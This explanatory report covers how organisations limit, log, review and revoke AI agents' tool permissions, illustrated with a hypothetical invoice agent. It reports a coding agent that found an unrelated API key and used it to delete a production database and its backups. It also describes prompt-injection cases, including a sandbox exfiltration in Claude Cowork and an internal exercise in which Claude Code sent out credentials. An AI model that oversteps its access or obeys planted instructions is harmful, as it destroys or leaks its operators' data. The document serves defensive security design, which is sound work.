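# Controlling AI agents' tool permissions and recording what was denied

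## What an AI agent's permissions are and what an authorization log records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software provides, such as searching a database, opening a file or sending a payment. The model itself only produces text. The agent affects the outside world only through tools, so an organisation limits an agent mostly by deciding which tool calls may run. Those limits are the agent's permissions, and an authorization log records how they applied to each call.

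Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). A well-trained model does not make up for carelessness in the other parts, because an attacker can still exploit it through a tool that allows too much. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies of four other countries that lists privilege escalation (a system gaining more access than it should have) and accountability gaps among the risks of agents (CISA, 2026).

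### An invented invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent may read invoices, look up suppliers and draft payments without asking anyone. It may release a payment only after a person approves it. It may never change a supplier's bank details, because anyone who got it to do that could redirect payments for genuine invoices to themselves.

An agent needs a grant for each thing it does. A grant is permission to use a tool, within any limits on arguments, data or time. A grant to draft payments might cover only suppliers already on the company's books. The policy is the set of rules that determine whether a tool call runs, stops, or goes to a person for approval. Anthropic offers users of its Claude apps similar settings for each action: always allow, needs approval, or block.

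The payment system here bundles the function for changing bank details with the others, so a rule has to keep the agent from using it. If the function came separately, it would be simpler not to give it to the agent at all.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose an invoice arrives with a fraudulent line of small print: the supplier has moved banks, so please update the account number before paying. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent has to process. The model follows the instruction and produces a tool call, which is a request by an agent to run a named function with given arguments. Here, the function changes bank details, and the arguments are the supplier's name and the new account number. The supplier's record has not changed yet.

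The request goes first to the runtime, the program that runs the model in a loop and feeds it the results of its actions. The runtime can apply its own rules and drop the call. If it passes the call on, it often uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for this kind of traffic.

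Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes an exchange in which a client inside the runtime requests a server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model, which selects the next step. A server may list only the tools allowed by the authorization sent with the request, so some tools may never be visible to the agent. This limits the agent but usually leaves no denial to record, because a model doesn't normally call a tool that is missing from its list.

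An organisation can place a gateway between the client and the server, a service that calls pass through on their way to the tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one called Bedrock AgentCore Gateway. Once the customer attaches a policy to it, the gateway blocks every call that the policy does not expressly permit, but only among calls routed through it. Calls to a tool that the runtime runs on its own machine do not pass through the gateway, and neither do calls over a direct connection to the payment system, such as one that a developer set up for testing and forgot about.

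The target system, in this case the payment system, comes last. It has its own user accounts and access rights, and it can refuse a call that both the runtime and the gateway allowed.

The runtime, the gateway and the target system are the three enforcement points, the places where a tool call can be stopped. An instruction telling the agent never to touch bank details is not an enforcement point, because the model also reads the small print on the invoice and may follow that instead. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* puts organisations that leave authorization to the agent's own reasoning on the lowest of its five maturity levels.

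The checks run in order, so a call that the runtime stops never reaches the gateway, and one that the gateway stops never reaches the payment system.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before a gateway can apply a policy to a call, it must identify the caller. This step is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often as a prerequisite to access. Authorization comes next, and NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity describes "authorize" as a decision to grant access. The invoice agent can prove its identity and still have no right to change bank details. Authentication gives no protection in the fraud above, because the agent making the bad request is the real invoice agent.

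An agent also usually acts for somebody, and it is less settled who then counts as the caller. If an accounts clerk starts the invoice run, the caller could be the agent, the clerk, or the agent on the clerk's behalf. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose tying specific users to agents so that someone stays accountable for what the agent does. They ask the public about the harder parts, including how to bind a human approval to the agent's identity and how to make logs tamper-proof. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and still takes feedback on a rolling basis.

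Practice lags behind even the settled part. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations leave out authentication. A log in such a system can show that a call took place, but it can't reliably show who made it.

### Denials, and failures that resemble them

A denial is a decision by an enforcement point that a tool call may not run. It is also a denial when the gateway stops a payment because the company's approver rejected it. If the bank details stay unchanged, an enforcement point may have denied the change, but there may be another reason.

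A model can also decline to act before any permission is checked. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and the document that guides this training recommends "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. If the model had recognised the deception in the small print, it would have made no tool call, and there would have been no request for an enforcement point to check. That would be a good outcome, but the company's controls would remain untested, and a better-written note might still deceive the same model.

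Tool errors are harder to distinguish from denials, because software often reports both in the same way. Model Context Protocol defines two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover malformed requests, unknown tools and server faults. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a failed connection to another service or a date in the wrong format, and the reply marks them with an "isError" flag. The protocol has no separate kind for denials, so developers report them as one of these two. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a write-up from a Japanese cloud consultancy, reproduces the log line that AWS's gateway wrote for a call it had denied. The line has the ordinary "isError" flag, and only the message text, which begins "Tool Execution Denied", identifies it as a policy decision. Adobe's *Tool-level errors* (2026) even lists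 insufficient permissions as a business logic error, alongside a resource that the tool could not find. Counting error flags will therefore give the wrong number of denials.

Sometimes the policy check fails. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes an error that appeared after Jinno attached a policy to an existing AWS gateway. Jinno first took it for an ordinary rejection, but the error type was different and, according to its message, the policy evaluation had failed. According to AWS, such errors can occur when the gateway lacks the permissions it needs to evaluate a policy. A gateway without them may also deny every call, including calls that the customer's policy permits. These denials don't reflect that policy, though they may look safe because no forbidden call gets through.

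A timeout, when the client stops waiting for a response, is the least informative of these outcomes. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a timeout has no assigned code, and developers should make sure it can't be mistaken for an error from the other side. The company knows after a denial that the function did not run, but after a timeout the payment system may still have released the payment. The NSA points out that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that running an operation twice has the same effect as running it once. An agent that treats a timeout as a denial and tries again could therefore pay the invoice twice.

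### Stopping an act and revealing it

Auditors already had terms for what an enforcement point does. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US public companies' internal control over financial reporting, distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to keep errors or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find those that have already occurred. These terms fit agents fairly well, and they may apply quite directly to an agent that moves money.

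AWS's policy engine can serve as a preventive or a detective control. According to AWS, its enforcing mode allows or denies calls, which makes it preventive. Its log-only mode evaluates the same rules and logs the decisions but lets every call proceed, so it should be detective. However, when Classmethod tested log-only mode in December 2025, the gateway's log entries looked identical whether the policy would have allowed or denied the call, so they could not be used to identify forbidden calls. The product was new then and may have changed.

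When the gateway blocks the change of bank details, it protects the money, and the company can learn from the record of the block that someone is planting instructions in its invoices. That is useful even though the company lost nothing, because it could then warn the real supplier, look for the same small print in other invoices, and investigate how the sender knew to try.

The PCAOB standard also distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when it works as intended, and deficient in operation if the design is sound but the control does not work that way in practice. For example, a policy has a design deficiency if its author forgot the rule on bank details, and an operating deficiency if the policy is correct but a configuration change let the agent's traffic bypass it for a week.

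An auditor can judge much of a control's design by reading the policy and following a single call from end to end. To judge operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked as designed throughout the period under review, the auditor needs evidence from across that period. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of misstatements. Similarly, a year without a diverted payment does not show whether the rules stopped any attempt or nobody made one.

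### What goes into the log

An auditor would look first for a decision record, which is a log entry of what the agent requested, on whose behalf, what the enforcement point decided and under which rule. The authorization log is the collection of all these records, and it covers calls that an enforcement point allowed, denied or sent to a person. The log is complete if it contains every event that it should.

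Many systems record less than this. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes, but a developer could easily read that as logging only the tools that ran. The NSA found that many implementations keep no log or only minimal operational data, and it wants logs that help detect authorization failures. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes more complete logging, with every enforcement decision sent to the company's logging service. But this can cover only the decisions the gateway makes, and the gateway is one of three enforcement points.

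The invoice agent's records have grown up unevenly, as each part of the system came with its own habits:

| Enforcement point | What it checks | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Its own rules, before a call leaves the agent's program | Calls that ran; nothing about a call it stops |
| Gateway | The policy, for each call that reaches it | Every decision: allowed, denied or sent for approval |
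| Payment system | The access rights of the agent's account | Its refusals, which it forwards to a central log |

In the fraudulent invoice example, if the gateway stops the change of bank details, there is a decision record. If the payment system refuses the change, the refusal appears in the central log. If the runtime's rules block it first, the money is just as safe, but none of the three places holds a trace of the attempt. The gateway's log has no gap, because the call never reached the gateway. Someone reading all the records together could not tell a day on which the runtime blocked a string of attempts to redirect payments from a day on which nobody tried.

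After a test, a company could find that its controls blocked every forbidden call an agent attempted but its log recorded only some of those attempts. It would then have to decide what it can claim about those controls.

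## Granting and reviewing an agent's permissions

Judging whether a denial was correct requires knowing what the agent was meant to be able to do, so the company with the invoice agent has to write that down first. Companies usually start by listing their agents and tools. They then name an owner for each agent, assign it an identity, write its grants, approve them, review them and eventually revoke them. Companies already do most of this for their staff, but it is harder with agents because nobody can fully predict what access an agent will need, and no personnel department notices when an agent's job has ended.

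### The inventory and the owner

The inventory entry for the invoice agent should give its purpose, its model and version, the people who may start it, the accounts it uses and every function it can reach. The five functions are reading invoices, looking up suppliers, drafting payments, releasing payments and changing bank details. Changing bank details belongs on the list even though the agent may never use that function, because a reviewer who doesn't know about it won't ask what blocks it.

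Agents that nobody registered are the hardest to list. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, employees sometimes connect AI tools through their work accounts without approval from IT. Old pilots are another source of unregistered agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey by a security vendor and an analyst firm, found that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these still had working credentials. Asking teams what they run will miss such agents. The company would probably find more by asking who uses each account and key on the payment system's list.

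Each agent then needs one named owner who can explain every permission it has been granted. For the invoice agent, the head of accounts payable is a better choice than the developer, who knows how the agent works but may not know whether the business still needs it to draft payments. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, Wing Security, a vendor, distinguishes agents that several teams share from personal agents, which work for one employee within that employee's access, and third-party agents, which come with a vendor's product. It is fairly clear who answers for a personal or third-party agent, but shared agents often have broad access and no clear owner. The invoice agent becomes a shared agent as soon as a second team starts using it.

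Owners also leave, so naming a deputy owner for each agent is an easy precaution. In October, Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, published a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK. Some reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left the organisation. Only 22% had a single named owner for each application, tracked in one system. That figure covers applications, but a company that can't name the owner of its payment system probably can't name the owner of an agent that uses it.

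### Whose identity the agent uses

Enforcement points apply grants to an identity, so the company has to decide whose name the payment system sees when the agent calls it.

If the agent has its own account, the company can keep that account's rights narrow and switch it off without locking anyone else out. But the agent logs in to the payment system with the same account whether a manager or an intern started the run, so either of them can use it to do anything the agent is allowed to do. An intern who can't open the directors' travel invoices could ask the agent to summarise them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

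An agent can use its user's token, which is data that software presents to show it may have access. This is quick to set up. If an agent drafts payments with a clerk's token, the payment system applies the clerk's limits, but it also records the agent's actions as the clerk's, so the log can't show who drafted a payment that the clerk later disputes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials this way destroys accountability. It recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, linked to the user or system operating them.

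Agents still commonly act with the rights of whoever launched them. Organisations allowed this in half of the cases in a larger survey that Delinea (2026) published in September, according to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles*. The survey covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, at organisations in eight countries that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Borrowed rights can make it hard to tell from logs whether a person or an agent acted. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* describes this problem, based on 228 responses to a survey that the vendor Aembit paid for.

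With delegated access, the clerk signs in and authorises the agent, which then receives a token identifying the clerk as the person it serves and itself as the one acting. The payment system can check both sets of rights, and the company can revoke the agent's access while the clerk keeps working. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, supports delegation, and the Model Context Protocol relies on it.

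The drawback is that every system along the path has to interpret both names and pass them on. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists failing to pass them on as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions and later systems can't apply the user's limits. A nightly run that no person starts has no user to name, so it has to use the agent's own identity, and its grants should be narrower to make up for the missing check on the user's permissions.

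The lifetime of a credential matters under all of these arrangements. An API key, a fixed secret that software sends with each request, works for anyone who obtains it and often gives access to far more than one task requires. Clubic reports that in April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment at the company PocketOS hit a credentials error, found an API key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and the backups in nine seconds. A review of the agent's own permissions could easily have missed that key.

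Short-lived tokens that work for only one system and one purpose reduce this risk. The company can also use a protocol called DPoP, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

### Combining the user's rights with the agent's

Once the payment system receives both the user's name and the agent's, the company can limit the agent to calls that both are allowed to make. If their limits on payment amounts differ, the lower one applies. If either would need approval for a call, the agent must have that approval too.

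Suppose a clerk in the company's northern office starts the invoice run:

| Action | Clerk's rights | Agent's grants | Agent acting for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Northern office | All offices | Northern office |
| Look up suppliers | All suppliers | All suppliers | All suppliers |
| Draft a payment | Up to $10,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Release a payment | After a manager approves | After a manager approves | After a manager approves |
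| Change bank details | Allowed | Never | Never |

If the payment system checked only the agent's account, the clerk could use the agent to read every office's invoices and to draft payments five times larger than the clerk's own limit.

If the payment system checked only the clerk's token, the limits on invoices and amounts would hold, but the agent could change bank details. The company gives the clerk that right because it trusts the clerk to phone the supplier first, but an agent with the clerk's token could make the change without phoning. The payment system would then accept the fraudulent change from the small print unless the runtime or the gateway had already stopped it.

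Limiting an agent to the permissions that it and its user both hold is sometimes too strict. For example, a company might want the agent to compare suppliers with a fraud watchlist that clerks may not read. If the agent could read the whole list during a clerk's run, the clerk could ask it for the contents. It is safer to grant both the clerk and the agent access to a separate tool that takes one supplier's name and returns only whether it matches. Reviewers can then find the exception among the grants.

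Checking one call at a time is not enough when an agent combines data. A clerk may be free to read each invoice, but a table of every price the company pays could be confidential. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

### Writing and approving the grants

Grants should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. A grant for the invoice agent might let it draft payments of up to $50,000, to suppliers already on the company's books, on behalf of accounts clerks, until the end of the financial year. The entry should also include the reason for the grant and the approver's name.

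Least privilege is difficult to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps, and Booth and colleagues asked the public how to do it. Granting broad access in case the agent needs it is easier, and many organisations seem to do this. In the survey by Cequence Security, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% actually gave agents least-privilege access. Extra tools can also make an agent worse at its job. AWS warns that an agent with hundreds of tools is more likely to pick the wrong one.

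The alternative is to give the agent few permissions at first and let it request more. SpruceID, a vendor that commented on the NIST paper, proposed sending these requests to a human approver or another authorised agent, with enough detail to be understood on their own. A request to draft a $62,000 payment would include the supplier, the invoice and the limit the payment exceeds.

Having people approve an agent's requests works only if the requests are rare. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. If the agent keeps making the same request, the owner should change either the grant or the agent's task.

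Approving a grant is a bigger decision than approving a payment because it allows every later call within the grant's limits, not just one payment. The agent's owner should therefore request the grant, and the person responsible for the payment system should approve it. If the developer both writes and approves a grant, nobody else has asked whether the agent needs the access.

The approver's name is worth recording. Nearly all the organisations in Delinea's September survey require a named person to approve at least some sensitive uses of AI, but only 36% of IT leaders could always trace a sensitive access event to the person who authorised it.

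### What a reviewer checks

A reviewer compares an agent's documented permissions with the access it actually has and with what it has done. AWS recommends doing this every quarter and removing unused permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

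Unused grants are the easiest to find, because the reviewer can list each grant with the date it was last used. Some may be for tasks that run only at the end of the year, so the reviewer should ask the owner before removing any. If the log records denials, repeated ones may indicate a missing grant or an attack.

An agent can use a permission every day and still not need all the access it gives. If an agent can draft payments of up to $50,000 but the largest it drafted all year was $18,000, the owner should have to justify the higher limit. A supplier lookup that returns tax numbers and private phone numbers also gives the agent more data than it needs to match an invoice.

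Tool descriptions need a separate check because whoever runs the server can rewrite them after approval without changing the tool's name. Suppose the description of the supplier lookup gains a line saying it also updates outdated records. A rule that permits the tool by name still allows the call, although the tool may now do something nobody approved. A malicious server operator could also hide instructions to the model in the description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. The company can save a copy of every description and argument list at approval, have software compare them with the current ones, and suspend any tool whose text has changed until someone has read the new version.

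Inherited rights don't appear in the agent's own list of grants. For example, an administrator may have added the agent's account to a group called "accounts staff" to fix a login problem, and that group may have the right to change bank details. The reviewer therefore has to check all the account's rights in the payment system. If an agent runs with a user's rights, the reviewer also has to examine that user's access, which may include privileges accumulated over years, according to Help Net Security.

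Some agents start sub-agents to do part of their work. If the invoice agent starts one to read attachments, the sub-agent needs access to the attachments but not to the payment system. In practice, it may receive a copy of its parent's token because that takes the least effort. The reviewer should check that each sub-agent has its own identity and that its rights are a subset of its parent's, and whether it can start further agents. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to pass authorization along a chain of agents so that rights shrink at each step.

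Finally, the reviewer looks for access that the agent no longer needs. For example, a developer may have given the agent temporary access to last year's invoices for a one-off clean-up that ended in March, and the access may still work in October. An expiry date on the grant would have ended the access without anyone having to remember to remove it.

### Reviews that should not wait for the calendar

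A quarterly permission review relies on little changing between reviews, but an agent can change a great deal in an afternoon while its permissions stay the same.

A new model may behave differently with the same tools. For example, the old model may have used the supplier search only for the invoice it was processing, while its replacement might browse the whole supplier file. The company approved access to the search with the old behaviour in mind. Some providers update a model without changing its name, so the company should keep the agent on a fixed version where it can and otherwise review the agent's permissions when the provider gives notice of an update.

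A new prompt can change an agent's task. If someone adds "resolve any mismatch between the invoice and the supplier's record", an agent that used to report discrepancies now has a reason to correct them, including a mismatched account number.

Reviewers have to consider a new tool together with the ones the agent already has, because permissions that don't look alarming alone can be dangerous in combination. Reading invoices is fairly harmless while the agent can't send anything outside the company. Once it can send email, a prompt injection could get it to forward the invoices to a competitor.

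A new data source, a new group of users, an incident or the owner's departure should also trigger a review. The most reliable way to make sure reviews happen is probably to build them into the release process, so that a change of model, prompt or tool can't go live until the owner has signed off on the grants it affects. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt shouldn't require a full review, because if every small edit needs one, people will start approving changes without reading them.

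### Revoking access

To revoke the invoice agent's access, the company has to end its running sessions, cancel its tokens and those of its sub-agents, disable its account in the payment system and delete any copies of its keys. The agent may keep operating for a while after the company cancels its tokens. According to Help Net Security, some organisations can revoke credentials at once but need more time to end the agent's session. Trying the old credentials afterwards shows whether the revocation worked.

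The September survey by Delinea suggests that many organisations can't revoke an agent's access promptly. Help Net Security reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders surveyed had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, and that about 51% of organisations checked AI access against policy in real time. If a payment system checks permissions at each call, a revoked grant stops working at the next call. If it checks only at login, the agent can keep its access until the session ends, and in some organisations nothing automatically removes it even then. It also took 55% of organisations a day or longer to notice an agent stepping outside its scope.

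A survey by another vendor, Cequence Security, found that only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorization at the moment it attempted an action. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 55% of companies could revoke an agent's access within hours of a breach, and 26% could cut off a rogue agent within minutes. The surveys used different samples and questions, and Delinea's figures cover AI tools in general as well as agents.

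All these companies sell products for the problem they measured, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. Respondents were describing their own work, which gave them a reason to play down the problem. Delinea's finding that 99.7% of organisations have a formal policy on AI access to data suggests that some respondents described their organisations too favourably. The surveys are decent evidence that the problem is common, but not of its exact size.

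### What NIST has proposed so far

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. It creates no requirements, and it focuses on agents inside an enterprise, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources for now. Besides OAuth, the candidate standards include SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which can create, update and remove identities across several systems. Next Generation Access Control, also a candidate, supports delegation and lets policies change in response to events, which might suit an agent that has just gained a new tool.

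The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk listing, reports over 600 formal responses. NIST released its summary on the project's online hub. NIST's August post also drew its topics from the comments and from talks with people in the field. It covers shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that run under a user's local account, and too much reliance on human approval.

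A separate NIST request for information covered agent security in general. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarize the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* and report wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published by NIST on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions.

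According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide with example builds. Until that guide appears, a company writing grants for an agent has NIST's principles and a list of candidate standards, but no design from this project to copy.

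## Checking each tool call before it runs

Grants take effect only when an enforcement point checks tool calls against them. The invoice agent may make hundreds of calls in one run, so software has to do most of the checking. Each check has to finish before the call runs, because the company may not be able to recover a payment afterwards.

### How an enforcement point decides

A cautious enforcement point could handle every call in this order:

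1. Identify the agent and the user it is acting for, if there is one. Deny the call if either identity is in doubt.
2. Look up the tool and check the arguments. Stop the call if the tool is unknown or an argument is missing or malformed.
3. Compare the call with every rule that forbids something. Deny the call if any of them matches, even if another rule would allow it.
4. Look for grants that cover this tool with these arguments, for both the agent and the user. If a grant requires approval, hold the call and ask a person.
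5. Allow the call if the grants cover it and any required approver has agreed.
6. Deny everything else.

Suppose a clerk in the northern office starts a run, and the agent tries to draft a payment of $8,400 to a supplier on the company's books. No rule forbids this, and the amount is below both the clerk's limit of $10,000 and the agent's limit of $50,000, so the call runs.

The agent then tries to draft another payment of $8,400, but to a payee the company has never dealt with. The tool and the amount are the same, but the grant covers only existing suppliers. Nothing allows the call, so the last step denies it. An enforcement point that checked only the tool's name would have allowed it.

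Finally, the agent tries to release the payment to the existing supplier. The policy requires a manager's approval, so the enforcement point holds the call and shows the manager the supplier, the account and the amount. The approval should apply only to those exact details. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one payment and release another.

Checking prohibitions first protects the company from later mistakes. Someone might add a broad rule that lets the agent do whatever its user may do in the payment system, forgetting that clerks may change bank details. The older rule forbidding the agent to change them would still apply. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine from Google DeepMind that works this way. They used Lean 4, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that adding a permissive rule can never undo a denial and that the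 order of the rules makes no difference. The proofs cover only how rules combine, so a policy could still lack a rule that someone forgot to write.

In other designs, the order of the rules matters. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime that applies its rules in this order: built-in safety checks, the limits of read-only mode, prohibitions for the current run, the rules of the application that contains the agent, and the rules of the chosen mode. Among the application's rules, the first match decides, so a broad permission listed above a specific prohibition would override the prohibition. The company would do better to put its ban on changing bank details among the prohibitions for the run, which Agentao checks before the application's rules.

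If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool's settings require confirmation and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues say the procedure denies calls when authority is ambiguous, but this last step allows them. A new tool could run without anyone's permission if its developer forgot to mark it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues present a design and three example uses but don't measure how well the rules work.

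### Where to put the check

The company can run these steps in the runtime, at the gateway or in the payment system. It can also limit the agent's access tokens with OAuth scopes and confine the agent's programs in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses they can reach.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The user's request, earlier steps and every call the model produces, including calls to local tools | What a script does after it starts; other programs that use the same credentials |
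| Gateway | The tool, arguments and identities, for all agents that connect through it | Local tools and direct connections; usually the conversation that led to the call |
| OAuth scopes | Whether the token covers this kind of action | Usually the payee, the amount and the reason for the call |
| Sandbox | The files and addresses that any program uses, including scripts | Whether a permitted connection serves a legitimate purpose |
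| Payment system | Supplier records, account rights and the current state of each payment | Where the agent got the payee's name; anything the agent does elsewhere |

A scope is a label on an access token for one kind of access, such as "payments:draft". Authorization is optional under MCP, but a server that uses it can refuse a call if the token lacks the right scope and tell the client which scope it needs, and the client can then ask the user for it. Scopes are a good way to keep an agent that only reads invoices away from payments. They do little to stop an agent from drafting a payment to the wrong payee, because "payments:draft" covers drafts to anybody unless the server adds its own checks. If the company issues one token with every scope, the scope check will never refuse a call.

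A sandbox has nearly the opposite strengths. It restricts a program regardless of the program's purpose, but it can't apply rules about things like invoices. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a weakness that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a sandbox on the user's computer. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

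Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the sandbox's own session token. It now treats every function available at an approved address as part of what the approval grants. Likewise, a network rule that lets the invoice agent connect to the payment system also gives it access to the function for changing bank details, unless another control blocks it.

The invoice agent needs checks in more than one of the places in the table. The gateway is the most convenient place for rules about payees and amounts, since one policy there can cover every agent the company runs. The payment system should enforce the same rules, because it will also receive calls that bypass the gateway.

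After a denial, an agent may try to do the same thing by another route. When Agentao denies a call, it returns a message telling the model not to do this. The message may save some wasted steps, but the model may not follow it, so the other routes need their own checks.

### Checking where an argument came from

Limiting payments to existing suppliers blocks payments to strangers, but the agent can still pay the wrong supplier or a fraudster who is already registered as one. The policy allows these payments because it permits both the tool and the payee.

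*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks the source of each sensitive argument in a tool call. Before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have written, a separate language model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, then writes a list of permissions for that task alone. A permission can fix an argument to an exact value from the request or from a trusted record, or it can require the value to come from a particular source, such as a bill the user named. Each permission also sets how many times the agent may use it and at which stage of the task. Ordinary software then compares every call with the list, without using a model.

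In one example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, but an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output to pay Mallory $100 instead. ToolFence blocks the payment to Mallory because the recipient differs from the one in the permission. It would also block a second payment to BillPay, because the permission covers one use. If the task turns out to need a tool that isn't on the list, another isolated model reviews the request and can add a permission.

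The invoice agent's policy has to require that the payee's account number come from the company's own supplier records. If it required the number to come from the invoice, the fraudulent small print would satisfy it, because the attacker wrote the invoice.

A check also offers little protection if it relies on evidence the model supplies. In one of Agentao's examples, an agent is allowed to reply to a customer if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9. The model provides that score with the other arguments, so a model that has followed a planted instruction could provide a high one.

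Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, using four models as the agent. AgentDojo has agents carry out tasks such as banking while planted instructions try to redirect them. AgentLAB uses longer attacks that spread their instructions over several records. These are some of the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Defence | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
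|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| Tool Filter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

PromptArmor removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, and Tool Filter restricts which tools the agent can use. CaMeL runs the agent's plan and tracks where every value came from. AttriGuard repeats a step with less influence from untrusted text to see whether the model would still make the call.

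ToolFence lowered the agent's task completion rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for CaMeL. On a subset of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds (1.63 times as long), while CaMeL raised it to 81.7 seconds (almost 13 times as long).

Three of the defences stopped every AgentDojo attack, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best ones. On AgentLAB, which is more informative, ToolFence did better than any of its rivals, but 29.4% of the attacks still succeeded. Spreading an instruction over several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

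Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, this time using the model Llama 3.3 70B and the ASB benchmark. Without the checks on arguments, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the ability to add permissions during a task, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, down from 44.3% with the full system and below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. A list of permissions set in advance was apparently too strict for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

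Another test of ToolFence replayed 285 unauthorised calls against increasingly detailed permissions. Permissions that named only the tool let through about 89% of the calls, while the full set of checks let through five. The size of that drop depends heavily on how the test was built, because many of the calls were added to break the rules on when a tool could be used and how many times. All five failures came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. ToolFence takes its permissions from the user's request, so it allowed the calls.

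Anthropic found a similar weakness in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack because the instruction came from the user. According to Anthropic, only limits on files and network connections would have stopped it.

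A clerk could make the same mistake by pasting a supplier's "new payment instructions" into a request to the invoice agent. A rule that requires account numbers to come from the supplier records would still deny the payment, no matter who requested it.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

An agent that can read invoices and send email could forward the invoices to a competitor. If the company needs to grant both tools, an enforcement point that checks each call separately will allow each step. To stop the leak, the enforcement point has to record what the agent has already read and use that record when checking later calls.

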